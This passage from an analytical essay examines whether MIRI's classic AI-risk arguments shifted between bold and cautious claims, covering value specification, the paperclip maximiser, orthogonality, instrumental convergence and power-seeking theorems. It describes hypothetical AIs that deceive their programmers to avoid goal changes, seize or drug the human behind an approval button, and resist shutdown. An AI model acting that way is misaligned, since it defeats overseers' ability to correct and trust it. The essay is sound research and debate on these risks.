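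The clearest evidence about whether the theory expected AI to understand human intentions comes from MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes in its 2017 version. It describes a hypothetical machine built to cure cancer that steals resources, ruins the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnaps people to experiment on. According to the agenda, building a system smart enough to work out what its makers intended isn't enough to prevent this. Humans know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, and use contraceptives anyway. An AI could likewise understand its makers' purpose and have no reason to adopt it.

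This passage is hard to reconcile with the claim that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people. MIRI published it years before GPT-4, so it can't be an excuse made in response to GPT-4.

In the same pages, the agenda calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine could read, even for simple tasks. But it compares this with recognising cats in pictures. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats, yet a system can learn to do it from examples, and the agenda proposes that a system could learn values in a similar way. Barnett concludes that the complexity of human values mainly shows that an AI must learn them, since nobody can program them in by hand. MIRI had already drawn that conclusion, but left open how hard the learning would be.

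### The paper, the talks and Arbital

One of Barnett's seemingly strongest quotations comes from Soares's 2016 paper on value learning: "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." Reading the line in context, Bensinger thinks Soares was imagining a programmer who looks inside an AI, finds the part that represents a person's preferences, and connects that part to the AI's own goals.

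An example from the same paper shows why this might be hard. Programmers want an AI to make as much diamond as possible. It models the world as atoms, so they give it a tool that finds carbon atoms. Then the AI learns nuclear physics and starts modeling the world as protons, neutrons and electrons instead. The tool may now find no carbon anywhere, so the AI can no longer tell which outcomes it is supposed to prefer.

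Bensinger's reading fits the surrounding paragraph better than Barnett's, because Soares says next that the AI's model of the person must survive this kind of change. But the paper supports Bensinger's reading only in part. Soares says that learning values from examples requires both a classifier trained on outcomes that people have labelled and a way to find what those labels refer to in the AI's picture of the world. GPT-4 is good evidence that people can build a classifier for outcomes described in words. It is much weaker evidence about the second requirement, because the people who write the descriptions have already put the outcomes into human terms.

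In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky used a fable to explain why he expected alignment to be hard. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy. When it becomes smarter, it asks to inject people with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. Later it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates. By then it understands its programmers well enough to know that they would change its goal if they found out, so it behaves in ways that reassure them.

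Barnett takes this to show that Yudkowsky regarded value identification as one of the main reasons for difficulty. Bensinger notes that the AI converses well in English. He takes the lesson to be that goals which look fine when an AI pursues them weakly tend to go wrong when it pursues them hard. These readings are compatible because the AI understands its makers, but the programmers have specified the wrong thing and then patched it badly. So the fable does present specification as a serious problem, in the demanding sense of specifying a goal that doesn't go wrong under a powerful search.

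In his 2017 talk, Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first difficulty he gave was that the objective Mickey set for the broom left out many other things Mickey cared about. He also said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in properly connecting the resulting objective to the part of the system that chooses actions. Barnett reads this as a clear statement of two separate problems.

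Bensinger replied that the broom isn't meant to be bad at English. He thinks the point is that even a small task is hard to turn into a set of preferences that an AI can pursue to the limit without doing damage, and that no obvious patch fixes this. He added that Barnett's confusion was evidence that the example might not be very useful. Bensinger is right about the broom's English, but Barnett hadn't said otherwise, and the talk supports Barnett well on specification. Soares named the missing terms as a difficulty and put value learning on his short list of critical work. This is hard to reconcile with the view that choosing the objective had always been a minor matter.

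The Arbital page on complexity of value, which Yudkowsky last edited in April 2016, defines the thesis in terms of an AI that must do the right things without looking at humans any further once its makers have finished it. Such an AI's preferences would need to contain a large amount of data. Yudkowsky describes the thesis as the denial of any "simple and non-meta" solution. A language model that learned from an enormous amount of human writing doesn't contradict this, because it contains a great deal of data and got that data by looking at humans. Bensinger similarly argues that GPT-4 can learn many very complicated things, so its grasp of human values hardly shows that those values are simple.

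Elsewhere in Arbital's discussion, however, complexity is used as an argument that alignment is difficult. According to a passage that Barnett quotes, an AI could have almost any goal, but this wouldn't by itself make a nice AI hard to build. If the right goal were nearly as simple as making diamonds, building a nice AI might be fairly easy. Complexity of value is the further claim that building one will be "quite hard" because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". This passage is the strongest single piece of evidence for Barnett, because it gives the amount of work needed to specify niceness as a reason why alignment is difficult. Yudkowsky had argued similarly in a post on "five theses". One of them was the complexity of value, which he took to imply a large extra difficulty in making AI friendly.

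Barnett also relies on Arbital's page about "the problem of fully updated deference", which he assumes Yudkowsky wrote. The page describes the central problem of value identification as finding a function that takes a purely physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value. Since a superintelligence would be good at working out the physical facts, such a function "probably solves the whole problem". As of 2017, no formal proposal for such a function had survived criticism.

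Bensinger had just said he didn't think MIRI ever considered Barnett's kind of function an important part of alignment, and this Arbital page is awkward for that claim. Barnett thinks Yudkowsky either wanted a function far better than human judgement or, more likely, considered even a human-level one an unsolved problem in 2017. But the function on this page has to start from physics, while GPT-4 starts from sentences. The sentence "My mother is outside the building and unhurt" already picks out the mother, the building and the fact that matters, whereas a list of the positions of all the particles in the street picks out none of them. So GPT-4 has made progress on a problem related to Arbital's, but not on the part that Arbital's wording stresses.

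### What MIRI's side conceded

Soares replied that he didn't particularly recall anyone arguing that AI would find humanity incomprehensible. His impression was that people had said an AI could of course read Wikipedia, look at some humans and work out what it needed to know, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". Barnett also quotes an earlier post in which Soares says he has long thought that most of the alignment problem lies in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and much less in deciding what to point it at.

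Yudkowsky replied that, if asked, he and his colleagues would have said that a superintelligence would be very good at predicting what people write. He regretted that they had no such statement on record about a system like GPT-4, because nobody had predicted GPT-4. Bensinger saw that a critic who suspected revisionism wouldn't find these assurances very convincing, so he went through the quotations one by one.

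He made two admissions. The first was that the label "value specification" is confusingly vague and that MIRI's use of it had probably been needlessly confusing. He said MIRI had reluctantly adopted it in 2014 for whatever part of alignment would be left over if people could already get an AI to reliably maximise diamonds, a part that had struck them as "smallish but nontrivial". Barnett had taken the term to mean a function that people could consult, whereas Bensinger says it covered a good deal more. Since MIRI chose a label it now finds confusing, readers who misread it are not entirely to blame.

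The other admission was that neither Bensinger nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans in general science. Bensinger called this an update to some of their models, but denied that it made alignment look easier. He argued that it would do so only if MIRI had believed alignment was hard partly because AI was bad at language, and nobody could find MIRI saying that.

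The timing may matter more than he allows. In 2010, someone on LessWrong wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky called this well said. The writer was discussing how quickly AI would advance, not alignment, and drew a comparison with chess, where computers took a few decades to get from legal moves to beating grandmasters. A forecast of a few decades hasn't yet failed. But the remark does suggest that Yudkowsky expected a short period between AI that understands people and AI that can overpower them. Bensinger's 2013 essay also depends on programmers having to write the objective before any machine can help them with it.

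Another commenter described the old problem as a paradox. An AI has to understand human values before it can care about them, but an AI capable enough to understand them would also be capable enough to kill everyone if it didn't care. The commenter thought GPT-4 had resolved the paradox because it understood human values before AI became that dangerous. Developers can therefore train a model towards what it already understands, although it might learn to deceive them rather than care about human values. A later reviewer of Barnett's post gave a similar history. In 2007, the reviewer wrote, people on LessWrong thought that a superintelligence could extract human values but would kill humans first, and by 2023 they had learned that a weaker system could extract those values too.

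GPT-4 seems to have removed an assumption about the order of events that had made some approaches to alignment look hopeless. It doesn't seem to have refuted a prediction that AI would misunderstand people, because MIRI hadn't made one.

### The preface and the argument over "outer alignment"

The dispute moved to the comments under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2024. In one comment, Yudkowsky said that the essay was about how much information has to get into a system's preferences. He used 13,333 bits as an illustration, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question, and said that anything from a hundred bits to a billion would present roughly the same problem. He said the essay didn't claim that this would be difficult, and that for all it argued, people might be able to type in 13,333 answers by hand. He added that he would have said "OBVIOUSLY yes" if anyone had asked him in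 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict how people would want the rescue to go.

One respondent suggested, as a charitable reading, that Yudkowsky had expected only systems far more capable than GPT-4 to misinterpret instructions. The respondent then asked whether he would count certain observations against his theory, such as an AI that matched a 99th-percentile human at long computer tasks, did what people intended and let them shut it down. Other respondents pointed out that tuned language models know what users want and mostly do it, with odd exceptions, such as writing a rhyming poem when asked for an unrhymed one.

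In May 2024, Yudkowsky added the preface, in which he rejected the claim about understanding and wrote that the essay's example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". He said it was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which mattered to a larger argument about what people would need to make a superintelligence want.

A reader objected that the Outcome Pump is plainly a parable. Yudkowsky had divided genies into three kinds, including very intelligent ones, and classed the Pump with those for which no wish is safe. In another essay from November 2007, he linked to the Outcome Pump essay while describing people who go wrong when "they wish to the genie of an imagined AI". Yudkowsky agreed that the Outcome Pump essay bears on AI, but said its point is about the task, not about any machine that might carry it out. The preface is therefore literally accurate,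 since the Pump is not an AI, but it makes the essay sound less related to AI than it was.

Barnett replied to the preface, though he couldn't tell whether it was aimed at him. He repeated that he had never accused MIRI of predicting AI that couldn't understand people. He was writing about what others call "outer alignment", the problem of writing down a goal that captures what people want. "Inner alignment" is the separate problem of getting the system to pursue the goal it was given. He thought the essay clearly portrayed an outer alignment problem, and that language models had made this particular problem look easier.

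Yudkowsky called the distinction "ahistorical and unYudkowskian" because someone else had invented it years after he wrote the essay, and he didn't think alignment divided neatly along that line. He also rejected the idea that developers could simply connect a function to an AI, because the function has to exist physically somewhere. If it consists of a person pressing a button to show approval, an AI that experiments to find out what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Either would get the button pressed as well as earning the approval would. Barnett answered that he was more optimistic about supervision, because judging work is generally easier than doing it and developers can watch their systems with tools that have no goals of their own.

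Barnett also replied that he was using "outer alignment" only as a convenient label for something already in the essay. This is a good reply, because a historian can describe inflation in ancient Rome without supposing that the Romans had the word. The objection would succeed only if the label added something that the essay lacks, such as the assumption that solving the outer problem leaves a separate inner one. Yudkowsky rejects that assumption, so anyone who uses the label to work out how much of his argument survives has to defend the assumption first.

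Another commenter argued that the two men were discussing different things. Yudkowsky was defending the narrow point that simple physical descriptions fail to capture what people want, which Barnett accepted. Barnett was criticizing the larger argument that Yudkowsky mentions in the preface, especially MIRI's version from around 2016 and 2017. He had used the essay only twice in his 2023 post, for minor purposes. The commenter seems right, so the preface doesn't answer Barnett's criticism, even if it is accurate.

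Barnett caused part of the confusion. About a year after publishing *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he wrote that he had been careless with his language. He had also revised the post. In a passage that Bensinger quoted in 2023, Barnett wrote only that GPT-4 is good at telling valuable outcomes from others. In the current version, he adds that GPT-4 "literally executes your intended instructions". Barnett had told Bensinger that he was adding clarifications, so he wasn't hiding anything. But a reader who compares Bensinger's reply with the current post will think that Bensinger ignored something that may not have been there.

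### Two arguments from complexity

Neither man had spelled out the larger argument. A commenter in the same thread did so, in two versions that use complexity differently. Both begin with the same four steps:

1. If you try to specify by hand what you want, you fail.
2. So what you want is algorithmically complex.
3. When people make a highly capable AI, some process gives it its values, and that process makes some values more likely than others.
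4. People want to influence the process so that the AI ends up with their values.

The argument from chance continues:

5. Nobody understands how to steer the process towards anything specific.
6. Without steering, the process probably favours simple goals heavily, so any particular complex goal is less likely to turn up.
7. Because human values are complex, an AI is unlikely to have them unless somebody intervenes skilfully.
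8. Nobody knows how to intervene skilfully, so an AI is unlikely to have human values.

The argument from pointing continues from step 4 in another way:

5. The more complex human values are, the harder it is to point at them.
6. The harder they are to point at, the more work it takes to influence the process.
7. So the more complex human values are, the more work it takes to give them to an AI.
8. Human values are complex, so this would take a lot of work.

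The commenter thought Barnett was attacking the argument from pointing by saying that people can point at something complex quite easily if they have a function that describes it. That reply doesn't affect the argument from chance, which doesn't depend on how hard it is to point at values.

Someone else then noticed that the argument from chance hardly depends on human values being complex. If a full description of human values takes N bits, and the process fills them in at random, the odds of getting the right description are 1 in 2^N. For Yudkowsky's illustrative 13,333 bits, 2^N is a number with 4,014 digits. If human values took only 100 bits, the odds would still be about 1 in 1.3 × 10^30. Even at 20 bits, far too few to define "human", the odds would be only about one in a million.

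The calculation is simplified, since several strings might describe the same values or values close enough to them. If M strings are acceptable, the odds become M in 2^N. But M would have to be astronomically large to make a difference, and Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile implies that few near misses are acceptable. Nearly all the pessimism therefore comes from the premise that nobody can steer the process. If that premise is true, simple values would be almost as hopeless as complex ones.

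Complexity matters again if people can partly steer the AI's goal. If they can reliably set 90 bits, a 100-bit goal leaves 10 bits to chance, and the odds are 1 in 1,024, which is poor but not absurd. A 13,333-bit goal leaves 13,243 bits to chance, so the odds barely improve. The commenter who criticised the argument from chance suggested a version like this, and thought it might really be the argument from pointing. In both, the difficulty grows with the amount of information that people have to get into the AI.

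A dialogue in the thread defends the argument from chance against Barnett's point that a function can be referred to briefly. Alice wants cow stem cells that will grow into good meat in a vat, and estimates that they need about 500 genetic changes. Bob says her target is no longer complex, because she can just refer to a published score that rates any genome for this purpose. Alice agrees that she now knows what to put in the genome, but she still has no way to put it there. The score is a short reference on her computer, but the cells don't run on that computer, and their growth won't produce 500 particular changes by accident.

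This explains well why a function that people can consult might not help much. But it assumes that Alice can't edit genomes, just as the argument from chance assumes that nobody can steer an AI's values. Another commenter objected that this described the world when Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, not the present one, where researchers have several plausible plans for directing an AI's goals by using what it has learned. Language models show that training can steer behaviour towards something quite specific. The two sides disagree about whether it also steers values, and a model's good behaviour doesn't settle that.

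The Arbital passage about the work needed to specify niceness is the argument from pointing, almost step for step. It even includes the claim that a nice AI might be fairly easy to build if values were simple, which is incompatible with the argument from chance. Yudkowsky's comments from 2024 are closer to the argument from chance, since he says that getting an AI to point at anything at all is the unsolved problem. MIRI's agenda contains parts of both. So Barnett attacked an argument that people on MIRI's side had made, and the defenders replied with a different one that didn't need the premise he attacked.

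### Applying the five conditions

Barnett never calls this a motte-and-bailey in his post, but others could, and the texts are sufficient to test that charge. The charge fails if the bold claim is that AI wouldn't understand human values, because none of the texts contain that claim, and the agenda and Soares's paper contradict it.

The charge of retreating to a weaker claim is stronger if the bold claim is that it would be hard to obtain a function that rates outcomes as people do. Yudkowsky's fable and the Arbital passage assert this, and so does Soares's talk, at least for a function that has to hold up under a powerful search. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore did make the bold claim, as the charge requires. The evidence that Bensinger made it is weaker, because it is mainly an essay he wrote before joining MIRI.

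It is less clear that the theory needed the claim. The conclusion that a powerful AI would be dangerous still follows if the texts say "it is hard to make an AI care" instead of "it is hard to specify what we want". Arbital's argument from the complexity of niceness no longer works with that change. So the claim supported one argument for difficulty, and the defenders can give up that argument and keep their conclusion.

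Whether the "all along" condition is met depends on interpretation. The 2014 agenda supports MIRI's authors when they say they always thought caring was the hard part. Calling this a retreat to a cautious claim is also strange, since hardly anyone outside the field would find it obvious that a machine which understands people perfectly might not care about them. Bensinger's statement that MIRI never considered the function important is more doubtful. The 2017 talk and both Arbital passages are evidence against it if "the function" means any usable account of what people value. They are much weaker evidence if "the function" means an account that merely matches an ordinary person's answers, as Barnett had just defined it.

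Whether Barnett's attack succeeded depends on the same ambiguity. GPT-4 is strong evidence that, well before superintelligence, people can get human-level ratings of outcomes described in words. Anyone who thought this would be very hard was wrong. But GPT-4 is only weak evidence about whether people can specify a function that rates outcomes described in terms of physics, or one that a superintelligence could safely maximise. The texts mostly describe these two versions of the problem.

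Nobody has shown that MIRI's authors later returned to the bold claim, and Barnett gives no example of it. Yudkowsky still says that a lot of information has to get into an AI's preferences, but he said so openly during the argument. By 2025, MIRI was instead saying that choosing the right goal is the less difficult part. The motte-and-bailey charge therefore fails on this condition, even if a critic wins every dispute about interpretation. A lesser complaint survives. MIRI's authors had once given the difficulty of specifying values as a reason for pessimism, and when Barnett asked how much of that reason was left, they mostly answered a claim he hadn't made.

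## Other claims said to have a bold and a cautious version

The argument about human values lasted so long partly because "value specification" could mean two things. Critics have found a similar ambiguity in other parts of the classic theory. In each case it matters whether the same person made both the bold claim and the cautious one, and whether the theory's conclusion needs the bold one.

### Orthogonality

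The cautious claim is that a highly intelligent machine could have bad goals, and the bold claim is that it probably will. Bostrom made the cautious claim in 2012, when he wrote that nearly any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined" with nearly any final goal. He came close to the bold claim in the same paper's conclusion, where he wrote that a machine that values only the decimals of pi is "no less possible—and probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. But he hedged this claim about engineering and did not include it in his orthogonality thesis.

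Yudkowsky has often described possible minds as a space. In a 2023 podcast he said that "the space of minds is VERY wide" and that all humans occupy one tiny corner of it. He used a similar picture in his 2008 chapter to warn readers against assuming that an AI would think like a person. That warning depends only on the space being wide. Predicting how an AI would think also requires assuming that building one is something like picking a mind from that space at random.

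The AI researcher Ben Goertzel included this assumption when he tried to reconstruct the argument in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, written when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. He complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument, so he wrote one himself. In his version, an AI that isn't provably friendly probably ends up with a design from the "vast majority of mind-architectures" that don't fit human values. The reconstruction is reasonable, but its wording comes from a critic of the argument.

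Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, attacked the assumption directly in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argued that the minds people could build soon take up a tiny part of the space of possible minds, because few learning methods work well and nearly all the training data is human writing. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. His general point is good, because what matters is which minds training produces, not how many are conceivable. The experiment is weaker support, because it shows that training runs vary less than the number of parameters suggests, but an image classifier doesn't want anything, so the result can't show that the minds training produces would have similar goals.

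The cautious claim is fairly easy to accept. In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan went through a list of the theory's main claims and agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice". Anyone who agrees with him has a reason to check an AI's goals before trusting it with much, but no reason yet to expect those goals to be bad.

Yudkowsky and Soares now state the two claims separately. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, which supplements their 2025 book, they write that a superintelligence "could in principle pursue any ultimate ('terminal') goal", and add that in practice, at least with current methods, such machines can end up with a huge variety of goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape. This is not a retreat, because they assert the bold claim openly and give separate grounds for it. Whether the bold claim is right depends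 on how well training can steer an AI's goals, as it did in the argument from chance.

### What the paperclips were for

The paperclip maximiser, the best-known example of an AI with a strange goal, destroys the world because it cares only about paperclips. People have drawn different lessons from it. Some take it to show only that a very intelligent machine could want something pointless. Many others think it is about a machine that follows a careless order too literally. It could also illustrate a failure of training, in which people try to teach an AI a sensible goal but it comes to care about something arbitrary instead.

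Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) uses the paperclip example twice. The paper first argues that machines need not have human motives, since one might have as its sole goal "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". This is the orthogonality thesis, nine years before Bostrom's paper on it. The paper later describes how such a machine could come about. Its well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and it turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

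The detail that somebody ordered paperclips appears in later retellings, not in Bostrom's writing. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, for example, described a computer "programmed to produce as many paper clips as possible" in its February 2022 version. Still, the careless-order version is closer to the 2003 paper than the training version. Bostrom assumed that designers would specify the machine's motivations, and he recommended giving it an explicit goal structure with one clearly identified top goal, so a wrong goal in such a machine would be one that somebody had written down wrongly.

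LessWrong's wiki changed its account of the paperclip example over time. *Paperclip Maximizer*, as last edited in September 2020, explained that paperclips were a convenient choice because nobody was likely to build such a machine and the goal carried little emotional weight. A copy catalogued as *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) still credited Bostrom with first describing the example. By April 2023 the page had become *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, about an AI that fills the universe with tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. According to a historical note on the page, many people had taken the example to be about an AI with the wrong instructions, but the intended lesson was "inner alignment failure", in which people give an AI one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to them.

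The revision text of Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* shows how the wording changed. Editors first credited Bostrom, then conversations between him and Yudkowsky around 2003, and then a message by Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list. They also changed "The originally intended lesson was" to "Yudkowsky has since stated the originally intended lesson was". That change was an improvement, because readers can now see that this is Yudkowsky's later account of what he meant.

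In these texts, the arbitrary goal came first, the design mistake appeared in the same paper, and the training lesson followed about twenty years later. Yudkowsky may well have had the training lesson in mind in 2003, but only something he wrote at the time could show that. Using "inner alignment" to explain the 2003 example also conflicts somewhat with his 2024 reply to Barnett, in which he called the division into outer and inner alignment ahistorical. An editor wrote the words on the wiki, so Yudkowsky hasn't necessarily contradicted himself. But a defender who uses "inner alignment" this way can hardly object when Barnett uses "outer alignment" to explain an essay from 2007.

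The training lesson isn't more cautious than the careless-order lesson, but chatbots are much weaker evidence against the training lesson. Russell tells a similar story about a machine that gives everyone tumours so that it can cure cancer quickly. The philosopher David Thorstad tried this story on GPT-4o, which was by then far from the best model. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he reports telling it that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asking whether it would infect everybody with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence against the idea that a clever machine will take a careless order literally. We can learn little from it about a machine whose training left it with an arbitrary goal, because such a machine might give the same answer.

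People at LessWrong thus disowned the lesson that had come to look wrong, which is the sort of thing critics complain about. But it isn't a clear case of a motte-and-bailey, because journalists and encyclopedias did much to spread the careless-order version, and the note is open about the disagreement. The rest of the page doesn't yet reflect the note. It still explains the danger by pointing out that life, learning and joy "are not specified as goals", and advises programmers to build in human values or the ability to infer them.

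The word "paperclips" has also acquired a broader meaning. Carlsmith uses it for any outcome that is as good as random from a human point of view, and says readers of Yudkowsky easily conclude that intense pursuit of a slightly wrong goal always leads to such an outcome. The usual argument is that a powerful search finds the cases where two similar goals differ. Carlsmith notes that this argument is not conclusive, because it doesn't establish how small a difference is enough. He adds that if the smallest difference were enough, most people would be paperclip maximisers to each other, since their values differ too. This claim about small errors is much bolder than the 2003 example, which requires only a machine with a worthless goal.

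### Instrumental convergence

In 2012, Bostrom stated both versions of instrumental convergence in one sentence. He wrote that certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The first part is the cautious claim, and the quoted part is the bold one.

In *Instrumental divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) argues that something can be useful to an agent without being rational for it to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with his aims, he points out, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take. Whether it is rational to pursue something also depends on the risks, the alternatives and what has to be given up. He notes that people often say an AI "will be incentivised" to acquire resources, which could mean either that resources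 would be useful to it or that it would be rational for it to pursue them. He calls this "a motte-and-bailey", but he is describing informal discussions and doesn't name anyone who switched from one meaning to the other when challenged.

Thorstad makes the same distinction and adds a stronger claim:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
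- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Most people pursue money to some extent. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, and hardly anyone seriously seeks to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad quotes three recent academic papers that define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who wrote one of them, attribute that definition to Bostrom, though it is weaker than what he wrote. But authors who use the weaker definition usually go on to argue for the stronger claim or assume it, so they haven't given it up.

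Bostrom did argue that the pursuit could go very far for a superintelligence with no serious rivals and technology good enough to build self-copying space probes. Taking more resources would then require so little sacrifice that even a slight benefit would justify it. A machine that wanted just 32 paperclips could make them and then use extra resources to recount them repeatedly, provided that it had no better use for those resources. He also wrote that agents without such technology, or with competitors of similar power, may often find that the benefit doesn't justify the sacrifice. This is an argument for something like Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but it depends on the machine already being supreme. Gallow would add that a sacrifice is whatever the agent doesn't want, so saying that expansion requires little sacrifice already assumes something about the agent's desires.

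To see how much follows from rationality alone, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. Every possible way the world could turn out gets a number for how much Sia wants it, and these numbers are independent of each other and have the same average. In a one-off choice between two options, she is then exactly as likely to prefer either. With three or more, she leans towards options whose results are more certain. The reason is that the value of an uncertain option is an average over several random numbers, and averages tend to fall near the middle. If the numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and an act leads to outcome *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the spread of the act's expected value is

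*σ* × √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²).

An act with one certain outcome has a spread of *σ*, while an act with four equally likely outcomes has a spread of *σ*/2. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best available option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, the chances that Sia picks each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

Gallow finds two further tendencies: the agent tends to keep its present desires and to favour options that leave it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to stay alive, gather resources, improve its own mind or develop technology. He concludes that the tendencies he found support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best. Even the tendency to keep present desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that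 a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

These results aren't very reassuring about an agent like Sia. Gallow also proves that when she chooses among *n* acts and can care about every difference between them, each act has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance, even if one of them is disempowering humanity. He undermines only the claim that convergence makes this act likely. He assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and suggests that an AI trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task.

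Other researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is typical. The most influential attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. For example, suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to a single final state, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it prefers. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, three-quarters place the highest reward in the room, and in those cases a patient agent avoids being switched off. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind, but only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at others' expense.

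Thorstad, who had circulated an earlier version of his paper as *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), objects to counting in this way. He imagines adding a place called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as count sheep. If Dreamland has twelve states, the highest reward is there in twelve of every sixteen reward orderings, so most agents would go there. Adding Dreamland would then be an easy solution to the problem of dangerous AI. But if a clever agent would see that the twelve states are much alike and treat them as one, counting states is a poor guide to whether it would accept being switched off.

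Thorstad also asks how an agent comes to have its rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling those values would make him a criminal, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. The argument from the width of mind space has the same gap, because counting the possibilities doesn't show which of them training will produce. This gap leaves the danger unproved, but it doesn't show that training is safe. Thorstad is optimistic largely because language models understand morality and give decent answers, evidence that MIRI discounts.

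Tarsney (2025) is more moderate in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it might not predict much. That seems about right for Goal Pursuit. The classic theory's conclusion also needs support from facts about the AI's goals and how much power it already has.

Turner's change of position is the clearest one here, because he said what he was changing and why. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, an early post about his results, he admitted that one of the relationships he had shown was "a bit tautological" and said he was softening the language of his previous post. He still thought there was a good chance that the stronger theorem was true.

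### Coherence arguments

Much of the reasoning about power assumes that an advanced AI will act to maximise a utility function. People often support this assumption with results about agents that others can exploit. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps they have the fruit they started with and are three pence poorer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function if its preferences meet certain conditions, which rule out such circles.

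The theorem is the cautious claim, and nobody disputes it. The bold claim is a forecast that advanced AI will be such a maximiser, with goals about the state of the world. LessWrong's page on the squiggle maximiser states this without qualification, calling an artificial general intelligence "simply an optimization process—a goal-seeker, a utility-function-maximizer". Eleven years before the page was edited to say this, Bostrom was much more careful about a similar argument concerning beliefs. A clever bookmaker can offer someone with inconsistent beliefs a set of bets that they are sure to lose overall. But Bostrom thought this gave no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency, because an agent that doesn't bet, or expects no such bookmaker, has little to lose and saves effort by thinking less.

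Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection in 2018, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch, and a utility function assigns 1 to any history of the world in which it twitches at every moment and 0 to every other history. The robot maximises this function perfectly, though it has no use for power and nobody would call it dangerous. So the claim that an AI will maximise some utility function does not rule out any behaviour, and concluding that its goals will be dangerous requires a further assumption about what the function scores.

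The commenter who answered Garfinkel at length in 2022 defended the argument but agreed that the theorem isn't enough by itself. After spending more than five hours looking into it, he didn't think Yudkowsky or anyone else at MIRI had claimed that it was. In his view, the core of the argument is about competition and economic efficiency: an agent that wastes resources by working against itself will tend to lose out to one that doesn't, so people will build the efficient kind.

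That is a better argument than the theorem, but it is a forecast about economics and needs its own evidence. A company can sell shoes very efficiently without having a score for every possible state of the universe. Competition would remove the inconsistencies that cost money, but it might leave many others. The theorem alone is not enough to support the many arguments from "power is useful" to "AI will pursue power" that, as Thorstad notes, treat AIs as something like utility maximisers. Thorstad adds that this assumption may not be obvious.

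It is harder to establish whether anyone used the theorem in place of the forecast. Garfinkel later softened his complaint about Yudkowsky's use of the theorem. Several editors wrote the unqualified statement on the wiki. Many people on LessWrong have also openly rejected the assumption or decided that it is empty, so they changed their minds rather than returning to the bold claim.

### Fast takeoff

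Garfinkel treated a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from human-level AI to AI far more capable than people, as a premise of the early arguments. The long reply to him called this a misrepresentation, and its author couldn't remember any writing that described a fast takeoff as necessary.

The early texts give a fast takeoff a prominent place. In 2003, Bostrom wrote that the last stage "may be very rapid, perhaps a matter of days rather than years". Goertzel made a "hard takeoff" the first step in his reconstruction. LessWrong's page on the squiggle maximiser contains both the bold and the cautious version. It introduces the machine's rapid self-improvement with "Most importantly", but a few paragraphs later it says the same disaster is possible without an intelligence explosion.

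The most careful study of the question is by Tom Adamczewski, who worked on it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, argues that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depends on a discontinuity, meaning that one system's abilities jump ahead instead of improving gradually. Three steps rely on it:

- A single AI can gain a decisive advantage over everyone only if it is far ahead of all the other AIs.
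- People can't solve alignment by trial and error, because they may not get a second try.
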